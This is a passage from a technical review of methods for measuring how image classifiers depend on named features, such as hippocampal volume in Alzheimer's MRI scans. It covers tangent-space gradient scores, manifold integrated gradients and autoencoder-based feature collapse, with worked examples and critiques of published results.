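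Pixel noise is an easy control to beat, though. Its expected score is $1/D$ for any network, which for $512\times512$ pixels is 0.0000038, almost exactly the measured value. A network's gradient usually varies more smoothly than noise from one pixel to the next, and that is enough to beat the control. Suppose the gradient were constant within blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, with an independent random value in each block. Brightness, whose gradient is 1 at every pixel, would then score $225/D$ on average, or 0.00086. The measured score is 0.00082, so it may reflect only smoothness and not how the network uses brightness. The score for extent is too high to explain this way, but it has another weakness. The gradient of extent, like that of an ellipse's aspect ratio, is largest far from the centre, so most of its length falls on the black surroundings. The score therefore depends heavily on how the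 network would respond to light in regions where the data have none.

The path makes this worse, because following a network's gradient through ambient space is a standard way to make adversarial examples.

A second experiment added a term to the training loss that rewarded aligning the network's gradient with the three features. The joint score rose from 0.12 to 0.16 at the image and from 0.14 to 0.19 along the path, and balanced accuracy was 0.688. Individually, only brightness scored higher than before, and extent fell from 0.038 to 0.024. It's hard to say whether the new network uses the features more, because the ambient gradient can change direction without changing the network's outputs on realistic scans.

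### Comparing gradients within the tangent space

Projecting both gradients onto the tangent space before comparing them fixes this. Suppose the ambient space has three dimensions and the tangent space at $x$ is spanned by the first two axes. Let the network's gradient be $(1,0,5)$ and the feature's be $(0,1,5)$. Their squared cosine is $(25/26)^2$, or about 0.92, which misleadingly suggests strong dependency because all of the agreement comes from the third axis, along which real data never vary. The projected gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and their squared cosine is 0.

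The ambient score can also be too low. If the feature's gradient is $(1,0,0)$, the squared cosine is $1/26$, or about 0.04, in ambient space and 1 on the manifold. Here every small realistic change that alters the output also alters the feature.

With perpendicular unit tangent vectors as the columns of $Q$, the projected score is

$$S_T(x)=\frac{\langle Q^{\top}\nabla g,\;Q^{\top}\nabla f\rangle^2}{\lVert Q^{\top}\nabla g\rVert^2\,\lVert Q^{\top}\nabla f\rVert^2}.$$

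Backpropagation directly supplies the two gradients with respect to the code, $J^{\top}\nabla g$ and $J^{\top}\nabla f$, without $Q$, but their cosine differs from that of the projected gradients. Suppose the projected gradients are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are perpendicular, and a unit step in the first code number moves the image ten times as far as a unit step in the second. The gradients with respect to the code are then $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, with a squared cosine of 0.96. The correct inner product is $(J^{\top}\nabla g)^{\top}(J^{\top}J)^{-1}(J^{\top}\nabla f)$, which undoes the scaling.

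Projection also raises the score expected by chance. A random direction in a $k$-dimensional tangent space has an expected squared cosine of $1/k$ with any fixed direction, and three random directions have an expected joint score of $3/k$. On a ten-dimensional manifold that is 0.3, so a joint score of 0.12 would be worse than chance. The control therefore has to be a random feature projected the same way as the target.

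Either cosine ignores how long the gradients are. A network that is already certain of its answer may have a tiny gradient that happens to point exactly along the feature's, and it will score 1. It therefore helps to report the slope as well,

$$\frac{\langle Q^{\top}\nabla g,\;Q^{\top}\nabla f\rangle}{\lVert Q^{\top}\nabla f\rVert^2},$$

which is the change in output per unit of the feature when the image moves in the on-manifold direction that raises the feature fastest. For the certain network the slope is close to zero.

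### How much of a gradient is on the manifold

The numerical example would matter little if the gradients of real networks lay mostly along the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues measured how far they do with the tangent fraction, which is the length of a vector's projection onto the tangent space divided by the vector's full length. They applied it to attributions, which explain a network's output by assigning one number to each pixel. The simplest attribution is the gradient. Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a baseline image to the input, then multiplies the average at each pixel by the difference between the two images.

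The six datasets were artificial digits at two resolutions, handwritten characters, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and photographs of retinas. On all six, the plain gradient was better aligned than a random vector but less well aligned than the other three methods. On the lower-resolution digits, its mean fraction was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for Input × Gradient and about 0.1 for a random vector. The plain gradient's fraction rose to 0.68 after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it.

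The network has over 99% test accuracy, but its tangent fraction of 0.31 means that only about a tenth of its gradient's squared length is on-manifold. If a feature's gradient lies wholly in the tangent space, the ambient score $S(x)$ can't exceed the square of the tangent fraction, so this network scores at most 0.1 even if that feature accounts for everything the network does on real digits.

The fraction also changes during training. It was no better than chance before training, rose quickly in the first steps, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, except under adversarial training. Two networks that treat real digits almost alike can therefore have quite different ambient scores if one trained for longer.

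Bordt and colleagues also proposed that attributions are more structured and explanatory the larger their tangent fraction. They asked 30 students, most with no experience of machine learning, to compare pairs of attributions. In 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, the students judged that Input × Gradient highlighted the object better 217 times, and that the plain gradient did 36 times. In 600 comparisons on digits, they found the tangential part of an attribution more structured than the perpendicular part 580 times and never found it less structured. In another 600 comparisons, between two different attributions for the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger tangent fraction 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average fractions differed only slightly (0.38 and 0.32).

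This is good evidence about what looks orderly to people but weak evidence about what explains a network. The tangential part is a weighted sum of the decoder's directions of change, so it looks structured whatever the network does, as the researchers observe. Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the image, so some of the object's outline may show through regardless of the classifier. In the 2023 workshop version, Bordt and colleagues state the hypothesis more cautiously, as a claim about which attributions are perceptually aligned, meaning they look meaningful to a person.

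### Alignment without dependency, and the reverse

Projecting random noise onto the tangent space produces an attribution with a perfect tangent fraction that has nothing to do with the network. This attribution fails a standard sanity check, which requires an explanation to change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Bordt and colleagues therefore claim only that alignment is necessary for an explanation, and say that the attribution must separately be shown to depend on the model.

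A subtler problem is that the gradient can be large on objects that are irrelevant to the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals and carries no information about the class. In ordinary networks the gradient was large on both blocks. They call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights the place where the digit appears in other images. They proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the dataset, for networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. In adversarially trained networks the gradient was large only on the digit.

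BlockMNIST shows that a large pixel gradient need not mark the pixels that determine the class. Bordt and colleagues also cite it as a case where the tangent space is a poor guide to importance, since the tangent space covers everything that can vary in an image, relevant or not. The example supports this second point less well. If the square looks the same in every image, no small realistic change affects it, and an exact projection onto the tangent space would remove the gradient on the square. If the square were replaced with a second digit that has no bearing on the label, the objection would hold in full, because that digit's shape varies along the manifold. A random tangent vector would then highlight both digits equally.

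Shah and colleagues also tested ordinary image collections, where nobody knows in advance which pixels matter. They retrained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image and another on only those with the smallest. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate. This assumption held for a simple network trained on pictures of house numbers. Across four collections, however, they found that standard networks could grossly violate it, while adversarially trained networks satisfied it reasonably well.

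Bordt and colleagues prove that high accuracy does not guarantee on-manifold gradients. In their example, the manifold is a closed curve that runs along the edges of a cube in any number of dimensions. Half of its length is parallel to the first axis, and the other half is perpendicular to it. The label is the sign of the first coordinate $x_1$, with a small gap around zero. For these data, the two-layer network that separates the classes by the widest margin depends only on $x_1$, so its gradient points along the first axis everywhere. The network classifies every test point correctly, but its gradient is wholly on-manifold for about half of the points and wholly off-manifold for the rest.

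The construction also reveals a weakness in the projected score. On the stretches perpendicular to the first axis, the projected gradient is zero and $S_T$ is undefined, although $x_1$ decides the answer there as much as anywhere else. The zero is correct for small realistic changes, since even a slight change to $x_1$ at those points leaves the curve. Changing $x_1$ while staying on the curve requires moving along it and around a corner, and no gradient at the starting point contains information about that path.

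### Integrated gradients along the manifold

Integrated gradients take in more than one point by adding up gradients along a path $\gamma$ from a starting image $x'$ to the image $x$. The attribution of pixel $j$ is

$$A_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_j'(t)\,dt,\qquad \sum_j A_j=g(x)-g(x').$$

The second equation, called completeness, means that the attributions add up to the difference in output between the two images. The original method integrates along a straight line through ambient space, usually from a black image, so the line passes through darkened copies of $x$. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the output tends to rise steeply at the start of this line and then level off. Where the output is flat, the gradients are mostly noise, which the integral adds to the attributions.

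Their alternative is to follow a geodesic, the shortest path between two images that stays on the estimated manifold. They encode both images, place intermediate codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$ on a straight line between the two codes, and then shift the intermediate ones by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\,\delta}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\lVert\phi(z_{i+1})-\phi(z_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta=1/T$. This makes the decoded images change by small, even steps. The procedure needs up to 300 rounds of descent for each image, besides the training of the variational autoencoder.

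Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of perturbing the image. The geodesic reduced it from 7.65 to 1.86 on photographs of 37 breeds of pets, and from 15.26 to 3.46 on photographs of flowers. The attributions also changed less when the input changed slightly. The researchers then altered images so that the straight-line attributions would imitate those of an unrelated picture. For one network on the pet photographs, the similarity between the attributions before and after the attack was 0.43 with the straight line and 0.87 with the geodesic (1 means identical).

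The comparison with the attack favours the geodesic because the attack was designed against the straight line. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their method. They also trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the figures don't measure how the method performs on a classifier trained on the original photographs. A black image is not on the manifold of pet photographs, so to start from one, they had to add plain black and white images to the autoencoder's training data. The path from black to a dog counts as on-manifold only because of those added images.

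Keeping the path on the manifold makes the total attribution reliable, but not necessarily the attribution of each pixel. The path moves only in tangent directions, so the contributions from the off-manifold part of the network's gradient cancel when summed over the pixels, but they can still distort individual attributions. Suppose the path brightens two pixels equally, in the direction $(1,1)$, and the network's gradient is $(6,-4)$. For a unit step, the pixels receive attributions of 6 and −4, which sum to 2. The on-manifold part of the gradient, $(1,1)$, gives the same sum but attributes 1 to each pixel. The remainder, $(5,-5)$, has no effect on the output along the path, but it dominates the attributions a user would see. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space at every step would remove it.

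Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, make the related criticism that following a geodesic doesn't ensure that the attribution lies in the tangent space. They keep the straight line and use gradient descent to find a starting image that reduces the off-manifold part of the attribution. In their three published examples, the squared tangent fraction was above 0.91 with these starting images and 0.05 to 0.24 with black, noisy and maximally distant ones.

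Their comparison with chance uses the wrong threshold. The fraction they report is squared, but they compare it with $\sqrt{k/d}$, the chance level for the unsquared fraction. On CIFAR-10, with 144 tangent directions and 3,072 pixel values, this gives a chance level of 0.22 instead of 0.05. Their report that the usual starting images fall well below the chance line on this dataset therefore does not show that those images do worse than chance.

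A more basic problem is that the method optimises the quantity it then reports. The projected noise shows that an attribution can have a high tangent fraction without explaining the network, so selecting for a high fraction doesn't provide evidence that the attribution explains it. The method also picks whichever starting image scores best for each input, so the output difference being explained varies from one input to the next. The quantity that the descent minimises falls to zero as the starting image approaches $x$, where there is no difference left to explain, and the paper excludes only a starting image exactly equal to $x$. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, still describe the choice of starting image as an open problem.

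To learn how a network uses a named feature such as an ellipse's aspect ratio, the natural starting image is the same ellipse with a different aspect ratio, and the natural path is one along the manifold on which the aspect ratio changes steadily. By completeness, the integral of the gradients along this path equals the difference between the network's outputs at the two ends. Running the network on both images is therefore enough to measure the overall effect, without computing gradients.

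## Collapsing a feature to one value and retesting the network

If a classifier relies on hippocampal volume, it should make more mistakes on scans in which every hippocampus has the same volume. Feature collapse tests this by moving every test image along the estimated manifold until the target feature reaches a common baseline value $b$, then running the network on the altered images without retraining it. Yinzhu Jin, Matthew Dwyer and Tom Fletcher proposed the method in *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions*, partly because the size of a gradient score is hard to relate to the feature's importance to the classifier. A loss of accuracy is easier to interpret, although it depends on choices that a gradient score avoids.

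### From a projection to a curve on the manifold

Collapse is simplest when the feature is a weighted sum of the pixels, $f(x)=v\cdot x$, where the vector of weights $v$ has length 1. Subtracting the part of the image that lies along $v$ gives

$$x_f=x-(x\cdot v)\,v .$$

For example, if $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $x=(3,\,1)$, the feature is 2.6 and the collapsed point is $(1.44,\,-1.08)$, where the feature is 0. Every other point also collapses to a feature value of 0, so the network can no longer use the feature to distinguish inputs. Subtracting $(x\cdot v-b)\,v$ instead sets the feature to a nonzero baseline $b$.

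Most features with names aren't linear. The direction in which an ellipse's aspect ratio rises fastest changes as the ellipse changes, so one has to take many short steps and recompute the direction at each. In the limit of infinitely short steps, the image follows a curve $c(t)$ with

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\nabla f(c(t)),\qquad c(0)=x,$$

and stops when $f(c(t))=b$. The feature rises along the curve at the rate $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$, so it never falls. Images that start above the baseline follow the curve backwards. For a linear feature the gradient is $v$ everywhere, and the curve is a straight line that ends at the projected point.

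This curve runs through ambient space, where it turns an ellipse into a smear with the right computed aspect ratio. Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher therefore encode the image first and follow a curve in latent space:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=J(z)^{\top}\,\nabla f(\phi(z)),\qquad z(0)=\psi(x).$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the feature with respect to the code. Every point on the curve decodes to an image on the estimated manifold, and the curve again stops where $f(\phi(z))=b$.

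Many on-manifold paths lead to the baseline, and this curve's path depends on how the autoencoder happens to scale its code. Suppose one code number lengthens an ellipse and another narrows it. Both changes raise the aspect ratio equally fast per unit of movement in the image, but a unit step in the first number moves the image ten times as far as a unit step in the second. The gradient with respect to the code is then $(10,\,1)$. Decoding a step along this gradient multiplies by the Jacobian again, so the image moves 100 units in the lengthening direction for every unit in the narrowing direction. The ellipse therefore grows as it changes shape. If the network is sensitive to size, this growth will also lower its accuracy.

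Multiplying the gradient by $(J^{\top}J)^{-1}$ before each step undoes the scaling, as it did in the comparison of gradients, and the ellipse in the example then lengthens and narrows equally. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, use a similar correction to find small changes that alter a classifier's answer. They also add a term that grows where the decoder is uncertain, which steers the path away from regions with no training data. On an artificial surface with a hole in the middle, plain gradient steps in latent space strayed from the data, but the corrected steps did not. The correction would also suit feature collapse, but it requires the whole Jacobian at every step, whereas the plain curve needs only one backward pass.

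### The algorithm line by line

A computer can only take steps of finite length, so Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher approximate the curve with steps of size $\alpha$:

1. Encode the image and decode the result: $z=\psi(x)$, $x'=\phi(z)$.
2. Set $s=1$ if $f(x')$ is above $b$, and $s=-1$ if it is below.
3. Repeat steps 4 to 6 as long as $s\,(f(x')-b)>0$.
4. Compute the direction $v=J(z)^{\top}\nabla f(x')$.
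5. Move the code: replace $z$ with $z-s\alpha v$.
6. Decode the new code: $x'=\phi(z)$.
7. Return $x'$.

The accuracy after collapse should be compared with the network's accuracy on reconstructions, not on the original images, because reconstruction slightly blurs even an image that already has the baseline value.

The condition in step 3 holds until the feature crosses the baseline $b$, so the loop ends with a small overshoot. To first order, each step changes the feature by $\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\lVert v\rVert=2$ and a baseline of 2.0, an aspect ratio that starts at 2.5 moves to 2.3, then 2.1, and stops at 1.9. An ellipse that started below the baseline would end above it, so the sign of the overshoot shows which side each image started on. With long steps, a sensitive network could still use this to separate the classes, with its answers reversed. The published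 results show little sign of this. The standard deviation of hippocampal volume after collapse was less than 2% of its original value.

The overshoot is easy to reduce. When the remaining distance is less than a full step, one can replace $\alpha$ with $|f(x')-b|/\lVert v\rVert^2$, which reaches the baseline to first order. One can then stop once the feature is within a chosen tolerance of $b$.

The loop can also run forever. If the feature reaches a peak in latent space before it reaches $b$, the direction $v$ shrinks to zero and the code stops moving. A baseline at the edge of the feature's range causes the same problem. For example, no ellipse has an aspect ratio below 1, so with $b=1$ the feature never crosses the baseline. The gradient is also undefined for a perfect circle, because neither axis is longer. A limit on the number of steps prevents an endless loop, but the user should then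 report how many images failed to reach the baseline, because dropping them would bias the test set towards images that were easy to change.

Long steps can also move the code into a region where the decoder had no training examples. Codes from a standard normal prior in $k$ dimensions typically have a length of about $\sqrt{k}$, so for a 20-number code, a length of 9 instead of about 4.5 is a warning sign. Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher do not publish their step size or the length of their codes, so anyone repeating the experiments has to tune both.

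None of the seven steps uses the classifier, so the collapsed images are the same for every network, and a user can test a network without access to its weights or gradients. The procedure also can't produce adversarial examples by following the network's gradient.

### Ellipses, hippocampi and cell nuclei

The experiments use three datasets. The ellipse dataset has 10,000 greyscale pictures with five varying factors, and only aspect ratio separates the two classes. The hippocampus dataset comes from brain MRI scans of 925 people in OASIS-3, a public collection. Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher cropped each scan to the region around the two hippocampi, used an automatic segmentation to black out everything but the hippocampi, and blurred the result slightly. The network's task was to tell patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The nucleus dataset comes from Lizard, a collection of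 microscope images of colon tissue, and has 2,000 nuclei for each of six cell types. The researchers cropped, masked and blurred these images too.

For each task, they trained a deep convolutional classifier and a variational autoencoder. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. They collapsed every feature to its mean over the dataset. As a control, they collapsed ten random linear features, which are randomly weighted sums of the pixels.

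The table gives the mean accuracy and its standard deviation. The hippocampus figures are balanced accuracies. Guessing would give 0.5 for the ellipses and hippocampi and 0.167 for the nuclei.

| Dataset | Collapsed feature | Accuracy | Drop from reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses | None, original images | 0.872 ± 0.010 | |
| | None, reconstructions | 0.854 ± 0.013 | |
| | Horizontal position | 0.770 ± 0.013 | 0.084 |
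| | Vertical position | 0.750 ± 0.017 | 0.104 |
| | Size | 0.812 ± 0.009 | 0.042 |
| | Aspect ratio | 0.494 ± 0.010 | 0.360 |
| | Random linear features | 0.786 ± 0.021 | 0.068 |
| Hippocampi | None, original images | 0.821 ± 0.020 | |
| | None, reconstructions | 0.816 ± 0.028 | |
| | Volume | 0.530 ± 0.027 | 0.286 |
| | Aspect ratio | 0.798 ± 0.029 | 0.018 |
| | Average brightness | 0.806 ± 0.026 | 0.010 |
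| | Random linear features | 0.816 ± 0.025 | 0.000 |
| Nuclei | None, original images | 0.606 ± 0.004 | |
| | None, reconstructions | 0.581 ± 0.002 | |
| | Size | 0.449 ± 0.013 | 0.132 |
| | Aspect ratio | 0.519 ± 0.007 | 0.062 |
| | Saturation | 0.468 ± 0.003 | 0.113 |
| | Hue | 0.482 ± 0.011 | 0.099 |
| | Random linear features | 0.524 ± 0.010 | 0.057 |

Collapsing the ellipses' aspect ratio reduces the network's accuracy to chance, as it must if the collapse works. This is good evidence that the collapse removes the feature, but it doesn't test whether the method can distinguish a feature the network uses from an equally informative one it ignores. To test that, one could train a network on images in which only size separates the classes, then test it on images in which both size and aspect ratio separate them.

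Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher conclude that the ellipse network doesn't depend on position or size, because collapsing them lowers accuracy by about as much as collapsing a random feature, or by less. The evidence is weaker for vertical position, since collapsing it lowered accuracy by 0.104, compared with 0.068 for the random features. A network with 87% accuracy may use position even though the labels don't depend on it. The decoder may also have contributed to the drop. Moving an ellipse to the middle of the frame changes most of its pixels, and if the decoder slightly distorted the ellipse's shape, the network would make errors because the task depends on shape.

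On the nuclei, collapsing size, saturation or hue lowers accuracy by more than collapsing the random features does, and the paper counts all three as used. The evidence is strongest for size. Accuracy with hue collapsed is only 0.042 below accuracy with the random features collapsed. The margin for vertical position in the ellipses is close to that, at 0.036, yet the paper counts vertical position as unused. Treating the two differently can be defended because the nucleus accuracies vary less from fold to fold, but a user who applied a fixed threshold would have to count both as used or neither. A drop of a few hundredths is meaningful only if the random control is sound, which needs a separate check.

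The hippocampus result is much clearer. Collapsing volume reduces the network's performance almost to chance, while collapsing the other features or the random control barely affects it. The result applies to a network trained only on images of hippocampi against a black background, where volume is conspicuous. A network trained on whole brains could use many other signs of the disease.

### Collapsing volume without the manifold

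Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher repeated the hippocampus experiment in ambient space, following each feature's pixel gradient without an autoencoder. Accuracy after collapsing volume was 0.772 ± 0.043, compared with 0.530 on the manifold. It was 0.814 ± 0.021 after collapsing aspect ratio and 0.819 ± 0.021 after collapsing average brightness. From the ambient-space figures alone, one would conclude that volume matters only a little, since collapsing it lowers accuracy by just 0.049 from its value on the original scans.

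The researchers suggest that the network's behaviour becomes unpredictable when the images leave the manifold, and the larger spread between folds is consistent with this. But the ablation doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth. When a hippocampus shrinks along the manifold, its shape or brightness may also change, as happens in real ones, and these changes may account for part of the larger drop. Running the same ablation on the ellipses would have helped, because the collapsed classes should be indistinguishable there, and any accuracy above 0.5 would show that the ambient version had failed.

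### Turning the drop into a score

Accuracies from different tasks are hard to compare because the networks start from different levels and guessing gives different results. Dividing the drop by the largest drop that guessing would allow puts them on one scale:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on reconstructions}-\text{accuracy after collapse}}{\text{accuracy on reconstructions}-\text{accuracy of guessing}} .$$

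For hippocampal volume this is $(0.816-0.530)/(0.816-0.5)=0.91$. In other words, collapsing volume removes 91% of the network's advantage over guessing.

The score of 0.91 does not mean that volume accounts for 91% of what the network uses, because scores for different features need not add up to 1. Those for the four ellipse features are 0.24, 0.29, 0.12 and 1.02, which add up to 1.67. Nor does 0.91 mean that volume alone would give a network 91% of this advantage, since the network might need volume in combination with something else. The score also describes the original network rather than the disease. Retraining measures what information is left in the images, so a network retrained on the collapsed scans might find other signs of Alzheimer's and recover much of the lost accuracy.

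The score is also less precise than two decimals suggest. Shifting the accuracy after collapse by one standard deviation (0.027) in either direction changes the score to 0.82 or 0.99. For weaker features, most of the score may come from the damage that any collapse does. Hue scores 0.24, but the random linear features score 0.14 on the same data. If the random features' accuracy replaces the reconstructions' accuracy in both the numerator and denominator, the score for hue falls to 0.12, while the score for hippocampal volume stays at 0.91.

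### Which value to collapse to

The choice of baseline can determine whether a network appears to depend on a feature partly or completely. For example, a network might add evidence from the shrinkage of the hippocampus, $a$, to evidence from its texture, $t$, which ranges from $-1$ to $1$, and answer "patient" when $a+t$ is positive. If the baseline for $a$ is 0, the network decides by texture alone, and its balanced accuracy might fall from 0.8 to 0.7, giving a score of 0.33. If the baseline is $-3$, the sum is always negative, so the network calls everyone healthy. It is then right about every healthy person and wrong about every patient, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its score is 1.

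Using the dataset mean as the baseline doesn't prevent this. If healthy people far outnumber patients, the mean is close to the healthy average, and collapsing the feature to it may push most scans to the healthy side of the network's boundary. It therefore helps to report how often the network gives each answer after collapse. If it always gives the same answer, chance-level accuracy can't show whether the network also uses other features. Repeating the collapse at several baselines, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the feature, shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline.

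Medical considerations may favour a particular value. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) address the similar problem of choosing a starting image for integrated gradients in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They require an image that gives the network almost no evidence of the disease, lies on the data manifold and stays close to the patient's own image. A black image fails partly because darkness can be a symptom. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, for instance, low values can mean that normal muscle contractions are missing.

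The mean volume of a mixed group of patients and healthy people might not meet the first of these requirements, because it could correspond to a mildly shrunken hippocampus. A test of whether the network would still recognise patients with normal-sized hippocampi should use the healthy average as the baseline and report accuracy on patients alone.

The mean of a feature may be a value that no real example has. For example, if half of a set of CT scans used a contrast agent that brightens blood vessels, vessel brightness forms two clusters, and no real scan has the mean brightness. A decoder with a connected latent space can still produce images with that brightness, but they fall in the gap between the clusters. An unusually large Jacobian at the end of the curve would be a sign of this.

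*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) argues that a generative model needs a latent distribution with two separate high-density regions to reproduce both clusters. Even a model with such a distribution cannot produce realistic scans at the mean, so the baseline has to be a value inside one of the clusters. Scans from the other cluster then cross the gap, but this does less harm than stopping in it because the network processes only the image at the end of the curve.

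Hue is a circular feature, an angle on the colour wheel where 0° and 360° are the same red. The ordinary mean of two reds at 350° and 10° is 180°, which is cyan. The correct method places each hue as a point on a circle, averages the points' coordinates and takes the angle of the result, which here is 0°. The algorithm also needs to change, because with a baseline of 10° it would lower a hue of 350° by 340° instead of raising it by 20°. Replacing $f(x')-b$ with the signed difference along the shorter arc fixes this. Most nuclei in stained tissue are some shade of purple, so the ordinary mean probably did little harm in the experiment above, but it would matter more in photographs of flowers.

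The latent space can also be an obstacle. As Zhang points out, the usual latent distributions contain no loops. An ellipse looks the same after a 180° turn, so its orientations form a loop, and a model without one has to cut the loop somewhere or fill in its middle. (Rotation angle is the only one of the five ellipse factors that the 2024 experiments don't collapse.) *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) addresses this mismatch by giving the latent space a chosen global shape. Enough overlapping normal distributions arranged around a circle form a ring with an empty centre, so *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models* goes too far in arguing that no mixture of normal distributions can contain a loop.

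### Accuracy or change in output

Accuracy can miss a dependency because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and a collapse turns ten correct answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy stays at 80%, although a fifth of the answers have changed. Accuracy also misses changes that don't cross the decision boundary. If a collapse lowers the probability of disease from 0.99 to 0.55 for every patient, the network's answers stay the same, but a doctor who reads the probabilities would notice the change.

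Measuring the output directly avoids both problems. The simplest version is the average squared difference between the network's output for the reconstruction and its output for the collapsed image. It needs no labels, so a hospital can compute it on undiagnosed scans. But it doesn't show whether the changes matter for the task, and it still depends on the baseline, because a baseline far from most images changes the output more.

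*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a measure for single input columns that needs no baseline. It replaces the value of column $i$ with a fresh random value $x_i'$ and computes

$$\tau_i^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl(g(x_i',x_{-i})-g(x)\bigr)^2\bigr],$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the other columns. The factor of one half is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance. A collapse can imitate this by giving each image its own target value, drawn at random from the values in the dataset, instead of a common $b$.

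When columns are correlated, the result again depends on whether the change is conditional or interventional. With a conditional draw, $\tau_i^2$ can be zero for a column that the network uses. If two columns are identical, for example, the second determines the first, so the newly drawn value always equals the old one. With an interventional draw, $\tau_i^2$ is zero only when the output doesn't depend on the column, but some of the inputs will be combinations that never occur in the data.

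### Features without gradients and small datasets

The algorithm needs the gradient of the feature, and many medical features don't have a useful one. A common way to measure volume is to count the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) brighter than a threshold $\theta$. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the count the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the algorithm can't start. A soft count solves this:

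$$f(x)=\sum_p \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(x_p-\theta)/w\bigr)} .$$

A voxel far above the threshold still counts as nearly 1 and one far below as nearly 0, but the value now changes smoothly between them and is one half at the threshold. The width $w$ sets how gradual the transition is. Most of the gradient is then at the organ's edge, where volume changes. Blurring the edge, as in the hippocampus images, leaves more voxels close to the threshold, which gives the algorithm a useful gradient at more voxels.

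Some features come from software that one can run but not differentiate. Since the code is short, one can estimate the gradient by changing each number in the code slightly, decoding, and measuring the feature again. This takes $k$ extra decodings and measurements per step. For a code of 20 numbers, that is reasonable if the software takes a second, but not if it takes an hour, as a full segmentation of a brain scan can. One can instead train a small network to predict the feature and follow that network's gradient. The curve may then raise the prediction without changing the real feature, so one has to measure the real feature on every finished image. Neither method helps with a categorical feature such as the make of scanner.

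Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher say their method is limited by its need for feature gradients and by the large sample its autoencoder requires. The hippocampus results are also limited by the size of the test set, which is 185 people per fold. At an accuracy of 0.816, chance differences in who is in each fold would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.028, which is as large as the reported spread. The average drops for aspect ratio (0.018) and brightness (0.010) are smaller than this, so the network may still depend weakly on either feature.

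McNemar's test would be more sensitive because it compares the network's predictions for each person before and after the collapse. It counts the people whom the network classifies correctly only before the collapse and those it classifies correctly only after, and checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. The user should also fit the autoencoder without the test images, since it will reconstruct images it was fitted to better than new patients' scans.

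### Later work

The group that devised feature collapse has since moved towards measuring the output. The doctoral dissertation *Towards Better Interpretability and Controllability by Exploring Latent Space Geometry* (Jin, 2025) places the collapse between the earlier gradient comparison and a newer method based on variance. *Feature Attribution for Deep Learning Models through Total Variance Decomposition* (Jin, Zhu and Fletcher, 2026) describes the newer method and applies it to OASIS-3 scans again. No other group appears to have published a replication of the 2024 experiments, so the hippocampus result rests on one dataset and one team's choice of autoencoder.

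Its main finding has some independent support. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* examined networks for the same diagnosis using 1,980 MRI scans. Instead of changing volume, it reduced the images to two brightness levels, which removes texture and leaves shape. It concluded that the networks rely heavily on volume-based features rather than on fine changes in the tissue. This is consistent with a dependency on hippocampal volume but does not isolate it, because the shape of every other brain structure is also left intact.

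## Features that move together

In whole-brain scans, the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces close to the hippocampus, usually widen as the hippocampus shrinks. If a feature collapse gives every hippocampus the same volume but also changes the ventricles, a network that uses only the ventricles loses accuracy, and the user wrongly concludes that it depends on hippocampal volume. The ventricles are a companion feature, meaning a feature that is correlated with the target and may change when the target does.

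*Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* assumes that staying on the estimated manifold preserves the other features of the data. This assumption can fail even when the manifold is known exactly and the data has only two variables.

### A network that ignores the collapsed feature

Let each input consist of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. The correct label is the sign of $x_1$. The network also outputs the sign of $x_1$, so it is always right and never uses $x_2$. The target feature is $x_2$, and the baseline value is 0.

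If the latent code is the input, the gradient of the target is $(0,1)$. The collapse moves $x_2$ to 0 and leaves $x_1$ unchanged. Accuracy stays at 1, which is the right result for a feature the network does not use.

A variational autoencoder would give a different code. Its prior encourages code numbers that are independent and standard normal, so the decoder has to create the correlation by mixing them:

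$$x_1=z_1,\qquad x_2=0.8\,z_1+0.6\,z_2 .$$

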